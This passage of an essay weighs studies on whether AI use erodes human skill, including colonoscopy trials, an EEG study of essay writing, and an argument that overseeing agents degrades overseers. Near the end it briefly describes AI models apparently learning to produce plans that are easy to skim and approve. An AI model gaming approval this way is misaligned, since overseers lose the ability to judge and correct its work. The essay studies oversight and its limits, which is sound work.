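AI wasn't the only thing that changed between the two periods the study compared. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men. Age alone can't explain the drop in adenoma detection. The doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points, but the median age fell only from 62 to 59. The drop also remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. However,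 they did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred, and the two groups may have differed in ways nobody recorded.

The decline was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates, so part of it could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not record how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they may have inspected it for less time.

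The result is harder to interpret because even when the doctors used the AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, which is below their earlier unaided rate. Perhaps their skill had declined so much that the AI couldn't make up for it, or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and finally without it again. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

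| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's results changed significantly between the two unaided phases, but the trial does not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a drop from 28.3% to about 23%. There were only six of them, and they may not have relied on the AI much, since it hadn't improved their results.

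Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that any decline might disappear once doctors stop using AI. Doctors used to the AI marking polyps might look less carefully on days without it, yet still be able to find them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced. Doctors in that study may also have improved with practice, which could have hidden a loss.

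*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. That study was observational, and a later prospective trial did not find the effect. This is reason to investigate further, but not enough to conclude that AI makes experienced doctors worse.

### What brain recordings can show

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, June 2025) reported an experiment in which 54 people each wrote three short essays in separate sessions. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third used no tools. In a fourth session, 18 participants wrote about a topic they had covered before. Those who had used ChatGPT now worked without it, and those who had used no tools now had ChatGPT.

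Participants wore electroencephalogram (EEG) caps, which measure small voltage changes on the scalp. The researchers calculated how strongly the signal at one electrode predicted the signal at another, a measure of connectivity. Connectivity was weakest overall in the ChatGPT group and strongest in the group without tools.

Brain connectivity does not measure skill, or even whether someone is thinking well. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna said that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad. It can mean deeper engagement, but also inefficient thinking or overload. EEG is also poor at locating activity deep in the brain, including the hippocampus, which is important for memory. The lower brain activity in people using ChatGPT is also unsurprising, since ChatGPT was writing their essays.

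The stronger claim, that using ChatGPT does lasting harm or creates "cognitive debt", depends on the fourth session. When former ChatGPT users wrote unaided, their connectivity was lower than the no-tools group's in its later sessions but higher than that group's in its first. This was also their first unaided essay, so they may simply have had less practice. Teachers and an AI judge gave these essays high scores, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of writing skill.

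According to the paper's discussion, 11% of the former ChatGPT users quoted correctly from their essays, compared with 78% of those who had started without tools. With 18 people split evenly, that would be one person versus seven. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out in their *Comment on* the study that another passage reports the opposite result. Even if the discussion is right, people who forget the wording of an essay may still be able to write one.

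Stanković and colleagues calculate that the experiment needed about 159 participants. They assumed a medium-sized effect and a 95% chance of detecting it, which is stricter than the usual 80%, but 54 participants is still a small sample for so many comparisons. The experimenters ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without clearly explaining how they chose the tests or corrected for running so many. They also counted "significant connections", which are connections that were stronger in one group than in another, and this count doesn't measure how strong any of them were.

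In the fourth session, no group returned to a familiar topic with the same tool, so the effects of changing tools can't be separated from those of repeating a topic. Evangelista (2026) argues in *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?* that the study's problems are conceptual as well as technical. The study offers reasonable evidence that people are less engaged while ChatGPT writes for them, but very little evidence that they lose a skill.

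### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues combine findings like these with Bainbridge's older point that operators lose the skills they need to take over. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Overseeing an agent takes skill. The overseer has to know the task well enough to judge the agent's decisions, keep track of its plan and notice when something is wrong.
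2. Prolonged use of AI erodes these abilities, because people get less practice at finding evidence, questioning it and solving problems.
3. Overseeing agents is this kind of use, because people approve and review work that they no longer do themselves.
4. Therefore, in the paper's words, "oversight degrades the overseer".

The first premise has some direct support. People with more Python skill fixed more of the silent errors in an agent's code, but programmers with more experience were no better at judging individual assertions.

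The evidence for the second premise is good on learning new skills but weak on losing existing ones. Shen and Tamkin showed that people learn less about an unfamiliar tool when AI helps them, at least in the first hour. For people who already have the skill, the colonoscopy results conflict. Mitchell and colleagues also cite the EEG study, but it adds little evidence.

The third premise is mostly an inference from other uses of AI. Someone who has a chatbot write an essay may barely read it, but a programmer who reviews an agent's code all day still gets some practice at reading code. Some developers say they feel distant from code they didn't write, but this doesn't show that they have become worse at reading it.

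None of these studies tests Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion. In the colonoscopy studies, the doctors looked for polyps without AI. To measure how well doctors supervise AI, researchers would have to count how often the doctors notice a polyp that the AI has missed. A direct test would randomly assign people to supervise agents or do the same work by hand for several months, then have both groups review the same outputs with known faults.

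The argument also combines changes that happen at very different speeds. In the permission-prompt trial, testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. People don't forget how to recognise a dangerous command within an afternoon, so the decline must have come from inattention, habit or differences between the testers. A break may fix fatigue, but people need practice to recover a lost skill and teaching to gain one they never had.

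Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself. Tired overseers approve more, and if developers train AI models on those approvals, the models may learn to produce plans that are easy to skim and approve. This is plausible because a user's approval is an imperfect sign of good work, but the paper doesn't measure this effect.

### Which skills are worth keeping

One reply is that skills change with tools, often for the better. Shen and Tamkin mention accounting software, which freed accountants from raw calculation to work on tax strategy. They also expect remembering a programming language's exact syntax to matter less than designing whole systems, and they left code-writing questions out of their quiz. A programmer who forgets some syntax but gets better at design may well become a better reviewer.

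Their trial showed no sign of such a gain, because the AI group also did worse on questions about concepts. But an hour is too short for people to develop new strengths. The reply is also weaker for debugging, a skill people still need when an agent's code fails.

Reviewing may also be a skill people can learn without being able to do the task. An editor who reads German well but writes it badly can still notice that a translation from German has dropped a "not". The better results in the second round of the silent-error study, even if partly due to suspicion, suggest that people can quickly get better at reviewing. The improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar errors, though, as with the students who practised on planted targets.

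Some skills don't need to be preserved. The family with the aquarium question loses nothing important if it forgets how to multiply by hand, because a calculator is reliable and always available. Polyp detection is a harder case. If the AI were always on, and doctors did better with it than they used to do alone, a drop in their unaided detection rate would matter only when the AI failed. But doctors in Poland found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures with the AI, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. The AI didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors either. On these results, neither group gained enough from the AI to make losing the skill acceptable.

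Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user is expected to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This is a good reason to expect that people will struggle to keep up with a running agent, but a less convincing reason to expect a permanent loss of skill, since the colonoscopy studies by Pedersen and Okumura are consistent with people coping well.

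### Tests of remedies

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. Overseers could regularly do tasks unaided, write down their own view before seeing the agent's, rotate between jobs, or take courses on judging AI output. Employers could also plant errors to check whether reviewers are still alert. These proposals draw on earlier research, but the paper doesn't test whether any of them preserves skill.

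The Polish colonoscopy study offers some evidence about unaided practice, although it was not designed to test it. After AI was introduced, the doctors still did 648 of 1,382 procedures (47%) without it. If AI did cause their detection rate to fall, working unaided almost half the time was not enough to prevent it. Practice may have prevented a larger decline, but the study had no group that used AI every time for comparison. Practice also might not help much if the problem is that doctors pay less attention when the AI is off.

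In some jobs, occasional practice would use up little of the time that AI saves. Someone who did one task in ten by hand would lose only about a tenth of that saving. Nobody has established whether one in ten would be enough to maintain their skill.

The fourth session of the EEG experiment comes closest to testing the effect of attempting a task first. People who had already written about a topic unaided showed higher brain connectivity when they returned to it with ChatGPT than regular ChatGPT users had shown in the first three sessions. They also asked ChatGPT for information more often. Kosmyna and colleagues suggest that students should try on their own before using AI. But only about nine people followed this order, and familiarity with the topic could explain what they did. The experiment also didn't test whether they later wrote better without AI.

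Asking the AI for explanations looks promising in Shen and Tamkin's trial, but the participants chose how to use the assistant. A better test would randomly assign some people to ask for explanations and others to ask only for code, then check weeks later which group finds more errors in code new to both.
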